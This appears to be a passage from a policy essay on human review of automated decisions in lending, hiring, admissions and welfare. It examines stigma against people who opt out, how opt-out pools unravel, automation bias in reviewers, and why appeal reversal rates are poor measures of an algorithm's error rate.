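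The officer normally has the applicant's file as well. In this example, a bad risk is three times as likely to opt out as a good one, so opting out divides the odds that an applicant is a good risk by three. If her file suggests a 95% chance that she is a good risk, opting out lowers the odds from 19 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, or an 86% chance. The table shows the same calculation for other files, and the result if the officer wrongly believes that bad risks are ten times as likely to opt out.

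| Chance of being a good risk, from the file alone | After a correct inference | After an exaggerated inference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 29% |
| 90% | 75% | 47% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% |

Suppose the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment. If the officer draws the correct inference from a request for a human, the request changes the decision only for applicants whose files put their chance between 70% and about 88%. An officer who exaggerates the inference will refuse applicants whose files put it as high as about 96%, and one who resents the request might refuse an applicant however strong her file is.

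Even dividing by three will often be too harsh, because the file usually contains part of the reason bad risks ask for a human. For example, people with missed payments may ask more often. An officer who marks an applicant down for missed payments and again for asking would then be counting the same fact twice. Among people with the same payment record, those who ask may be no worse risks than those who don't.

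A correct inference can also help the person who asks. If 15% of the good risks and 5% of the bad ones opted out, 92% of those who opted out would be good risks, and a request would count in the applicant's favour. In the Philippine hiring experiment, applicants who chose a human interviewer had slightly better test scores, so a recruiter there had no good reason to think less of them.

Proof helps to show whether an officer is drawing an inference about an applicant who asks for a human or is hostile to the request itself. If the officer was only guessing, a creditor's letter confirming that a debt belongs to someone else should restore the applicant's chances. If the letter makes no difference, he is probably reacting to the request.

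### How people judge someone who won't answer

Experiments on people who decline to answer questions suggest that observers react to more than the missing information. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven such experiments. In one, 178 participants played employers choosing between two job applicants. One admitted that his worst exam grade was an F, and the other declined to answer. According to *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016), a PBS article on the research, 89% of participants picked the applicant who admitted to the F, even though no grade is lower.

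In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John said that participants guessed a higher worst grade for the applicant who hid it, but trusted him less. So they had taken his silence as evidence of a flaw in his character, and this mattered more to them than the grade. Their higher guess shows that they were not exaggerating what his silence revealed about his grades.

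The researchers also tested this with money. They gave one player $5, and the player could send any part of it to a partner. They tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Players sent less to partners who had not answered personal questions. Chance had determined which partners hid their answers, so those partners should have been as trustworthy as the others. Perhaps the players applied a rule of thumb that works better outside the laboratory, where people choose what to hide.

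Observers judged a person harshly when they thought the person had chosen to hide something. Business Insider's *There's a simple but counterintuitive way to get everyone from potential employers* reports that participants preferred people who had left questions blank by accident to people who had refused to answer. Hiding a fact counted against people even when the fact was flattering, such as having donated blood. John expects the effect only where others anticipate an answer, for example when an application form asks a direct question. If so, a lender that presents human and automated decisions as two ordinary options should create less suspicion than one whose customers must refuse the normal process.

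These experiments are only indirect evidence about fallback channels. People who ask for a human often want to explain more about themselves, as the man living on severance pay does. A choice between two imaginary applicants also shows which one people prefer but not how strongly, and an employer with a full file might hardly care about one blank answer.

People seem to underestimate the penalty. When 103 participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were asked about drug use on a job application, 70% chose not to answer. A similar group playing employers preferred applicants who admitted drug use to those who didn't answer. If people who use a fallback are equally unaware of how others see them, strong applicants may keep asking for a human and being marked down for it.

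### How the pool unravels

If strong applicants notice the penalty, they may stop asking for a human. Suppose the loan officer whose pool is 57% good needs a 70% chance that an applicant is good, so he refuses everyone who opts out and can't offer further proof. The good risks have a lot to lose by opting out, because the algorithm would have approved most of them. If half of them stop opting out, the pool has 20 good risks and 30 bad ones, so only 40% are good. If half of the remaining good risks leave too, the figure falls to 25%. The bad risks have less reason to leave, since the algorithm would probably refuse them anyway. The officer's mild suspicion was correct at the start, but acting on it has made the pool worse, so he now has reason to be much more suspicious.

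The general argument comes from work on voluntary disclosure by Grossman and by Milgrom, both published in 1981. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) discusses it for American colleges that let applicants choose whether to submit standardised test scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a college assumes that anyone who doesn't submit one has the average, 50. Everyone above 50 then submits, and the remaining applicants average 25. If the college notices and assumes 25 instead, applicants between 25 and 50 start to submit. The rest now average 12.5, and the process continues until only people with the very lowest scores withhold them.

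In *Unraveling Privacy*, the legal scholar Peppet (2011) applied this argument to personal data. People with clean medical records and impressive credit scores will want to disclose them to get better terms. Others may then have to disclose theirs, because companies will think badly of anyone who stays silent. *Unraveling Privacy* describes this as a shift from consent towards coercion. People could face the same pressure not to opt out of automated scoring if lenders treat opting out as a refusal to be scored.

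Unravelling is usually far from complete. In *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, Chen and Jin (2025) had participants play applicants to a computerised college for 50 rounds. Each participant had a visible record and a hidden score, both from 1 to 5, and chose whether to report the score. The college admitted the half of applicants with the highest estimated totals. Under the harsher of two rules for missing scores, 93.5% of participants with the highest score reported it, but so did 21.7% of those with the lowest. If the pool had unravelled fully, nearly everyone above the lowest score would have reported.

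Participants with strong visible records risked less by withholding their hidden score, because the college estimated a missing score partly from the visible record. Among participants with a hidden score of 3, 89.6% of those with the weakest visible record reported it, compared with 21.4% of those with the strongest. Opting out of an automated decision may likewise be safer for someone whose file already looks good than for an applicant with a thin file, who has less evidence to counter a reviewer's suspicion.

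### What can stop it

A fallback pool is less likely to unravel if many people use it for reasons unrelated to their quality. Suppose another 100 applicants opt out because the lender's online form doesn't work on their phones, and 80 of them are good risks, the same share as among all applicants. The officer now sees 120 good risks and 50 bad ones. The pool is 71% good, which just meets his requirement, so the good risks have no reason to leave.

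McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, found signs of this effect in applications to 50 American colleges for entry in autumn 2021. The pandemic had made it hard to take a test in some places, and applicants from the worst affected areas were less likely to disclose low scores. A college could not easily tell whether an applicant from these areas who sent no score was hiding a bad one or had been unable to take the test.

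Direct evidence of quality also limits unravelling, because a loan officer who can check an applicant's income and payments has less need to judge her creditworthiness from her request for a human. A rule that hides the request from the officer prevents that inference altogether.

Organisations can also promise to ignore the choice. Many colleges said they would not penalise applicants for leaving out a test score. Dessein and colleagues interpret this as a rule of "no adverse inference", under which the college assumes that such an applicant has the average score of all applicants with similar grades and background, including those who submitted scores. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, the college keeps assuming 50 even though applicants who withhold their scores average 25, and this stops the unravelling.

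Keeping such a promise can be expensive. A lender that ignores the choice assumes that 80% of its 70 opt-outs are good risks, so without other evidence it expects 14 bad risks but gets 30. A manager who needs to reduce losses may be tempted to break the promise, and applicants would find this hard to detect. In the model, a college bound by a fixed rule like this can also be worse off than one that requires scores.

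Dessein and colleagues also show how an institution can benefit from not knowing the scores. In their example, a college wants to admit only applicants who score above 60, while the public thinks that everyone above 40 deserves a place. If all scores are visible, the public will object when the college rejects someone with 50. So the college makes scores optional and treats a missing score as 60, which isn't quite enough for admission. Applicants below 60 don't submit their scores. They average 30 as a group, so the public accepts the rejection of all of them, including those between 40 and 60.

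A lender could likewise use the poor average of its fallback pool to justify refusing good applicants whose cases nobody has examined individually.

### Applicants who withheld their test scores

College admissions data provide some of the closest field evidence on how institutions treat people who use an option like asking for a human. McManus and colleagues analysed 503,247 applications, of which 44% disclosed a test score. They could also see the withheld scores, which let them compare applicants in the same quarter of a college's score distribution. At 56% of colleges, applicants in the lowest quarter who withheld their scores had an admission rate at least three percentage points higher than those who disclosed them. In the highest quarter, applicants who disclosed their scores had an advantage of at least that size at 58% of colleges.

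If admissions officers had assumed the worst about every missing score, applicants with low scores would have gained nothing by hiding them. McManus and colleagues conclude that colleges generally kept their promise. But their comparison doesn't adjust for grades, and applicants who withheld low scores may have had better grades than those who disclosed them. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) found that when scores were optional, elite colleges enrolled more students with low scores and high grades, although they still had plenty of applicants with high scores. This also suggests that the colleges did not severely penalize applicants for withholding scores.

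Withholding a high test score hurt applicants to Dartmouth College more if they would be the first in their family to attend college. In the autumns of 2021 and 2022, 46% of applicants asked Dartmouth not to use their scores. Some had already sent their scores when they took the exam, so researchers later had access to about 5,000 scores that admissions officers had not seen. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) uses these to compare applicants with similar scores. Among first-generation applicants who scored 1450 to 1490 out of 1600, the college admitted 8.1% of those who disclosed their scores and 2.8% of those who withheld them. For other applicants in that range, the figures were 3.6% and 2.6%.

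This gap includes more than stigma, because an applicant who hides a score of 1470 loses the benefit of a strong result even if nobody thinks less of her for hiding it. To isolate the stigma, researchers would need to compare her with an applicant whose score was missing for a reason beyond that applicant's control. For applicants whose parents had been to college, the whole gap was only about one percentage point, so any penalty from stigma was probably no larger than that.

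Sacerdote and colleagues think the officers could judge applicants from more advantaged backgrounds by the rest of their files, because the officers knew those applicants' high schools and what grades there meant. A test score was much more important for someone from an unfamiliar school. In a fallback channel, people with unusual records may similarly be the most exposed to a reviewer's guesses, even though human review is often meant to help them.

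The admissions officers appear to have been more forgiving than the participants in the experiments by John and colleagues. The officers' colleges had invited applicants to withhold scores and told them that doing so would not count against them, and the officers had grades, essays and recommendations to read. An organisation probably has a lot of influence over how much stigma its fallback carries.

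No well-known study has measured stigma in a real opt-out channel for automated decisions. A lender could measure it by giving its loan officers pairs of identical files and randomly marking one in each pair as coming from someone who asked for a human. The Philippine experiment comes close to having the right data. If the recruiters knew which applicants had chosen their interviewer, comparing offers to applicants with the same interview and test scores would show whether the choice affected the recruiters' decisions.

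### A deaf applicant's complaint against Intuit

Fear of stigma can stop people from asking for a human. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), against the software company Intuit and its video interview supplier, HireVue, gives the example of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit during several tax seasons. In 2024, after her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview, in which applicants record answers to mostly spoken questions.

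D.K. knew that the system lacked subtitles for some of what she would hear, so she asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her that she could turn on subtitles in the software, according to the complaint, but she found no such option when the interview began. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which contained mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. She later received an email with advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

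She did not ask Intuit to waive the automated interview because, according to the complaint, the company had never offered this and she feared that asking would hurt her chances. Intuit's records would therefore contain no request for a human alternative from her, even though she had an unusually good reason to want one. A company that relies on counting such requests could easily conclude that its interview system works for deaf people.

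The American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on 19 March 2025, according to Public Justice (2025), one of the organisations involved. The complaint presents D.K.'s side of the dispute, and parts of it are inference. She believed, based on the email's return address and generic wording, that HireVue's automated analysis had produced the feedback. Those details don't establish that software scored her interview, or that she missed the promotion because of a low score. Even if her allegations are right, they are mainly about an inaccessible interview and a refused accommodation, and they don't show that anyone at Intuit thought less of her for asking.

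Requests for an accommodation also differ from other requests for a human because they usually reveal a disability. If an employer then rejects the applicant, it may be reacting to the disability, to the extra work or to neither. Many people avoid this problem by not disclosing their disability. *Systematic review of beliefs, behaviours and influencing factors associated with disclosure*, a 2012 review of research on telling employers about mental health problems, found several reasons for staying silent. In four studies, people concealed a problem so that others would treat them like anyone else. The review also found that some people thought colleagues didn't want to hear about it and that telling them would be a burden.

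Medical patients have similar worries. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 51% of patients who had withheld something from a clinician in one survey sample, and 38% in another, said they didn't want to seem difficult. Almost as many said they didn't want to take up more of the clinician's time. Patients may expect worse treatment than they would actually get, but the expectation alone is enough to keep someone with a strong case from asking for a human.

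### Families under suspicion in the Netherlands

When a system escalates a case, the person has no choice about reaching a human and may already be under suspicion. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The scores helped determine which claims the authorities flagged as potentially fraudulent and sent for human review.

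Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and the accusations disproportionately affected people from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government.

These families had not asked for a human, so their case is not evidence that people suffer for opting out. It does show how much harm can follow when officials start out suspicious of someone because of a machine's output. Even a fairly good model can lead officials to overestimate the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags half of those and 5% of the honest ones. Officials receive 10 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones. They would be right to look more carefully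 at these, since 17% are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims, but if they presumed that every flagged family was guilty, they would be wrong about five times out of six.

A loan applicant who expects a hostile reviewer can decide not to ask for one, but a family whose claim a model has flagged can't avoid the official. Honest families therefore stay in the pool of reviewed cases, instead of leaving as good cases do when a pool unravels, and they have to prove that they did nothing wrong.

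## Do reviewers decide for themselves or repeat the machine's answer?

A reviewer can think well of an applicant who asks for a human and still uphold the machine's refusal of her application because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. To the applicant, this looks the same as stigma. Unlike stigma, though, automation bias does not depend on how the case reached the reviewer. If he defers to the machine, he treats her file the same way whether she asked for the review, the software referred it to him or he picked it for a spot check.

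A lender could measure the two separately by extending the test for stigma described earlier, in which some of a set of identical files carry a note that the applicant asked for a human. It would use files that its algorithm would refuse, and also randomly vary whether its loan officers see the algorithm's answer. They might then approve these shares:

| | No note | Note that the applicant opted out |
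|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's answer hidden | 40% | 32% |
| Algorithm's answer shown | 25% | 17% |

Here the note lowers approvals by 8 percentage points, which is the effect of stigma. Showing officers the algorithm's answer lowers approvals by 15 points, which measures how much they follow the algorithm. This is a bias only if they follow it more than its accuracy justifies.

The experiment would not work for review on request. Hardly anyone appeals an approval, so the reviewer will know that the algorithm refused the applicant, even if the lender hides the score and reasons.

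### What ties a reviewer to the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may not move far from it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites many studies in which both experts and lay people deferred to automated systems. They missed problems the system did not flag and followed its advice even when other evidence contradicted it. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. This tendency, called automation bias, persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system. Explanations of the system's recommendations sometimes make people trust wrong ones more.

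A reviewer who has only the file the algorithm used may do best to agree with the algorithm every time. Suppose 100 refused applicants ask for review and 20 of the refusals are wrong. From the file alone, the reviewer spots 14 of the 20 errors but also reverses 24 of the 80 correct refusals, so 70 of his decisions are right. If he had upheld every refusal, 80 would have been right. Now suppose the applicants send letters from creditors and employers, and with their help he still spots 14 errors but reverses only 4 correct refusals. He then gets 90 right, which is better than upholding every refusal.

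Time targets make it harder for reviewers to gather their own information. A loan officer with ten minutes for each case can read the algorithm's reasons but can't wait for a creditor to call back. The evidence on time pressure is thin and comes from laboratory experiments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which participants who were short of time anchored on the score they saw.

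Paperwork can have a similar effect. If a reviewer can agree with a click but has to write a justification to disagree, he will probably disagree only when he feels sure, and may well uphold a refusal that he thinks is 55% likely to be wrong.

Reviewers may also worry about blame. A loan officer who overrules the software can be held responsible if the customer defaults, but if he upholds a wrong refusal, nobody finds out because no loan is made. Züger and colleagues note that bank staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. They also note that bonuses for accurate forecasts can encourage caution, while bonuses for loan volume can give staff a reason to overrule a refusal.

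### How Polish job centres sorted the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Formally, the program only advised and a clerk made the final choice.

The labour ministry kept the scoring secret, but researchers obtained it through a leak and a lawsuit brought by Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the 24 questions used. Eight drew on registration data such as age, sex and education, and the clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed answers. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, up to a possible total of 155, and more points meant that the person was supposedly less employable. Anyone with more than 22 points went into profile II, and anyone with more than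 59 went into profile III.

Many of the points were for attitudes. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and another 4 if she said she wouldn't have registered with other insurance. Saying that the job centre should find her work added 7, and being a woman added 1. A woman who gave all three answers therefore had 16 points before anyone had considered her education or experience.

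Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile I were mostly limited to job placement. Those in profile III, perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 people a year, were in practice shut out of most programmes. Their one advantage was free health insurance without having to look for work, so some may have been happy with that profile.

A clerk would have struggled to tell whether a profile was wrong, because the ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding a job. It had adjusted the formula on trial data until about 60% of people fell into profile II and 20% into each of the others, partly with the budget for programmes in mind. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, puts the actual shares at 2% for profile I, 65% for profile II and 33% for profile III.

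Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) called for a right to appeal after studying statistics from 100 job centres and interviewing officials and unemployed people. Some people made formal complaints or tried to game the interview, but they didn't know how the program scored their answers. The clerk was therefore the main safeguard against a bad result.

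Clerks rarely changed the program's result. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that they corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. Some evidently went along with the program despite a low opinion of it. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job centre staff called it useless in their everyday work.

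Earlier research had mostly explained this kind of deference by the limits of human attention and reasoning. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, instead identifies four kinds of influence on the Polish clerks: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Other facts about the system suggest how these could work. Programmes had little funding, so moving someone to profile II might not have helped them. Job centres were short of staff and had heavy caseloads. Clerks could not see the software's formula, which made its answers difficult to dispute, and they had to give a justification only when they disagreed. Clerks also differed in how they saw their task. Some let the computer decide, as HIIG reports, while others treated its answer as one part of a wider assessment.

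The 4% figure also misses some of the clerks' disagreement, because a clerk could change an answer instead of overruling the result. Suppose a man has 62 points, which puts him in profile III. If the clerk records his main reason for registering as help with finding work rather than health insurance, he drops to 58 points and the program recommends profile II. The clerk accepts this recommendation, so the records show no disagreement. Clerks did sometimes use the answers to steer the result, and some fitted the profile to what the person wanted.

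In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation listed the personal data the program used and the constitution required a statute to do this. The government abandoned profiling in 2019.

### Loan officers who depart from the software

Bank staff in Germany seem more independent, at least by their own account. The risk analysts who take over yellow-light cases have no clear answer from the software to repeat. An expert in credit risk told Züger and colleagues that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating, or refuse one despite a good rating, if he has reasons.

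Staff can also take a case out of the system when the form has no place for the relevant facts, as with the man living on his severance payment. One banking expert complained that online applications have no free-text field where customers can explain an unusual situation. Züger and colleagues regard handling such cases as a separate role. It differs from correcting the machine's errors because the software may have processed the data it had correctly.

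However, an independent reviewer can still be prejudiced. An adviser to business customers said that when he put forward a customer who looked sound to him, a colleague objected that the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher described lenders that turn down applications because an employee has a bad gut feeling, even though everything looks good, and said this happens more often with property loans than with consumer loans. This is neither deference nor stigma in the sense used here, since the colleague would have held the sector against the customer however the file had reached him.

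The study doesn't report how often staff depart from the recommendation, and people who are proud of their judgement may overstate how much they use it. Some interviewees also overestimated the software. Front-line staff called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fairly simple rules, and staff who think a system is cleverer than it is may trust it too much. The evidence is also less useful for review on request, because the analysts' freedom is best documented for yellow lights and applicants who ask for a review have usually had a red one.

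The way a system handles uncertain predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two approaches under British law, hiding an uncertain prediction from the human decision-maker or showing it with a warning. If the prediction is hidden, the decision-maker can't copy it. But predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little credit history in the data, so hiding them would send more of these groups' applications through a slower and less consistent manual process. Sargeant and colleagues think the warning is legally safer, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

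### Two experiments with opposite results

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested what people do when they are free to correct a recommendation. In their experiment, described in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two estimates for each profile were almost identical, and the students knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

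When students had to accept the estimate as it was, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. They also adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human estimates, although the numbers were nearly the same.

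The chance to intervene made the algorithm more popular, but the students didn't catch its worst mistakes. However, they had only short profiles to go on, which don't reveal when an estimate is badly wrong.

Admissions officers at a selective US university reacted less to an algorithm's scores. Lee and colleagues built two models to predict each applicant's chance of admission there. The models were about equally accurate overall but were trained on slightly different past data. They gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions round. Chance determined which model's score the officers saw.

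This allowed the researchers to measure whether showing the higher of an applicant's two scores improved the chance of admission. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, it raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out effects of more than about one point, but even that would be large for applicants, since it is a quarter of this group's admission rate of about 4%. More reassuringly, showing the higher score brought no overall benefit to applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had much better chances of getting in.

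The experiment can't show whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or used them but ignored small differences. The officers were experienced, and they also had essays and recommendation letters to read. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off. A reviewer who sees that a machine has refused a loan gets a much blunter message than an officer who sees a 6 instead of a 7.

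Polish clerks probably let far more through. The ministry later changed its target shares to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected the new formula to affect the profiles of more than one in ten unemployed people. If clerks corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, most of those changes must have taken effect, even though the people's own circumstances hadn't changed.

### Do oversight rules give bad systems cover?

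Green thinks the usual rules on human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts about government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, and seven call for meaningful human involvement, the standard that European and British regulators now apply. Others stress that staff keep their discretion.

Green starts from evidence that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so giving them the power to overrule it can make decisions worse. American judges, for example, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. If human oversight doesn't work, Green argues, a rule that requires it gives false comfort. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm without having to defend it, because a human is supposed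 to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on front-line staff rather than on the officials who chose the system. The Polish program fits this description, since the ministry designed the scoring and left the clerk responsible for the result.

Green is also skeptical of review on request. It relies on people to come forward after the harm has happened, and he doubts that reviewers would usually improve on the algorithm's decisions. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, include evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit the justification for public approval.

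The main reply is that the results depend on reviewers' authority, time and information. Green himself mentions an exception, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. According to Lee and colleagues, the study of that hotline found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In another study of the county, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were passed on for investigation, and staff reduced that gap to 9%. Sele and Chugunova also expect their result to vary with the reviewer's expertise and access to information.

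These findings count against the view that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they don't justify a rule that merely puts a person in the process. Lee and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not a general endorsement of human oversight. Green and his critics also disagree less than it first appears, because he would accept oversight that an agency has shown to work. Some German banks might be able to show this for their risk analysts, but Polish job centres almost certainly couldn't have shown it for their clerks.

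Nearly all of this research covers routine oversight, where staff see case after case and nobody has complained. Reviewers should defer less to the machine when someone has requested the review, because they know the answer is disputed, may have new evidence, and probably handle fewer cases. But the organisation has already announced its decision, so reversing it means admitting a mistake to the customer. Polish clerks who changed a profile during the interview did not face this problem, because no decision had been announced yet.

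Applicants notice a wrong fact more easily than a fault in the model, and reviewers probably do too. A reviewer can check whose debt is on a file without judging the algorithm. If an applicant says that the model treats her like a much younger borrower, the reviewer has to work out whether the model is wrong and by how much. The students in Sele and Chugunova's study were bad at that.

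## Does the reversal rate show how often the system is wrong?

The reversal rate alone doesn't show how often the system is wrong, because it also depends on which applicants ask for a review and how reviewers treat them. Suppose a lender's staff review 750 refusals in a year and reverse 315 of them, a reversal rate of 42%. The algorithm could be wrong in 3% of all its refusals, or in half of them, and the reversal rate could still be 42%.

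### What goes into the rate

Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong. Wrongly refused applicants ask for a review at the rate a_w, and rightly refused applicants at the rate a_r. Reviewers reverse a share r_w of the wrong refusals they see and a share r_r of the right ones. The reversal rate R is then

R = [e·a_w·r_w + (1 − e)·a_r·r_r] / [e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_r]

The reversal rate is the share of refused applicants who get a reversal divided by the share who ask for a review.

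Suppose the lender's algorithm refuses 10,000 people and 10% of the refusals are wrong. If 30% of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the other 9,000 ask for a review, reviewers get 300 requests with merit and 450 without. If they reverse 90% of the wrong refusals they review and 10% of the right ones, they make 270 + 45 = 315 reversals, which is 42% of the 750 requests.

The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time. The algorithm is wrong in 10% of its refusals in every row.

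| Change | Requests | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 315 | 42% |
| Wrongly refused applicants ask no more often than others (5%) | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| A confusing notice doubles requests from rightly refused applicants (to 10%) | 1,200 | 360 | 30% |
| Stigma halves both of the reviewers' reversal rates | 750 | about 158 | 21% |

The reversal rate could fall from 42% to 21% just because reviewers' attitude to people who ask for a review had changed, or because reviewers had begun to copy the algorithm's decisions. A regulator who saw the fall might mistakenly praise the lender for improving its algorithm.

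R equals e if both groups ask equally often and reviewers never make mistakes. In the second row the groups ask equally often, but R is 18% instead of 10% because half of the 90 reversals are reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers there see nine correct refusals for every wrong one, so they have many more chances to reverse a correct one.

Comparing a lender with itself over time is safer than comparing two lenders, but it can also mislead. If the algorithm's error rate doubled to 20% and nothing else changed, R would rise from 42% to 58%, which should cause concern. If the lender also introduced the confusing notice that year, R would rise only to 44%, and the increase in errors would be easy to miss.

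Algorithms with very different error rates can also produce the same figures. If only 3% of the 10,000 refusals are wrong and all 300 wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, along with 450 others, reviewers again see 750 requests and make 315 reversals. The figures are the same if half the refusals are wrong, but only 6% of the 5,000 wrongly refused applicants and 9% of the rest ask for a review. The request rate is 7.5% in every case, so publishing it alongside R would not help readers tell these algorithms apart.

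### How far the figures can narrow the answer

The economist Charles Manski is known for a cautious approach to missing data, which starts by working out what the known data imply without assuming anything about the rest. Applied to human review, this approach gives a range for the error rate.

Assume for the moment that reviewers are always right. Every refusal they reverse was then an error, and every refusal they uphold was correct. Among the refusals nobody reviewed, anything from none to all could be wrong. So the error rate is at least

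request rate × R

and at most that figure plus the share of refusals that nobody reviewed.

For the lender, the lower bound is 7.5% × 42%, or about 3%. Adding the 92.5% of refusals that went unreviewed gives an upper bound of about 96%. The true rate of 10% lies in this range, but so does nearly every other possible rate. Better reviewers would not narrow the range, because its width is the share of refusals that went unreviewed.

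The lower bound also depends on the assumption about reviewers. If a bank reverses some correct refusals to keep good customers happy, the lower bound will be too high.

If we also assume that people who don't ask for a review are no more likely to have been wrongly refused than people who do, the error rate can't be higher than R, and the lender's range shrinks to between 3% and 42%. This assumption seems reasonable where people can recognise mistakes in their own cases. The closures of American Social Security offices suggest that it is riskier where asking is hard, because the applicants who dropped out included many who would have won on appeal.

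### Four in five appeals succeed

American health insurance provides some of the best public figures on a large review channel. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

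Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the figures don't separate automated denials from denials by staff. They therefore can't measure the accuracy of any algorithm, though they are evidence about how appeals work.

The figures only show that between 9.3% and 97.8% of denials were wrong, because about 3.6 million denials were never appealed. Someone could conclude that 80% of all denials are wrong, but only by assuming that the unappealed denials were just like the appealed ones. Inferring that most denials are fine because hardly anyone complains is also a mistake, since it assumes that nearly all the unappealed denials were correct.

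Even the lower bound may count some correct denials as errors. It represents roughly 380,000 overturned denials, and KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the denial and the reversal may both have been correct, though the patient still had to wait for treatment.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If people with the strongest cases had been appealing first, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the success rate. The rate stayed high, which suggests that many of the denials that people didn't appeal could also be overturned, although the kinds of treatment that insurers deny may have changed over those years.

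Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. KFF's figures for 2022 show how badly a reversal rate can rank them. The last column is the product of the first two and is the lower bound on the error rate.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
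| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Appeals succeeded far more often for equipment than for any other service, but the share of all denials that reviewers overturned was about five times as large for ambulances as for equipment. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appeal equipment denials, or perhaps few people know that they can. We can't tell from these figures which service has the highest error rate, because most of the denials for each service could be right or wrong.

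Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In 2024, Kaiser overturned 51.0% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials, and Centene overturned 95.5%. But members and doctors appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and the insurer may resolve some disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

### A percentage without a count

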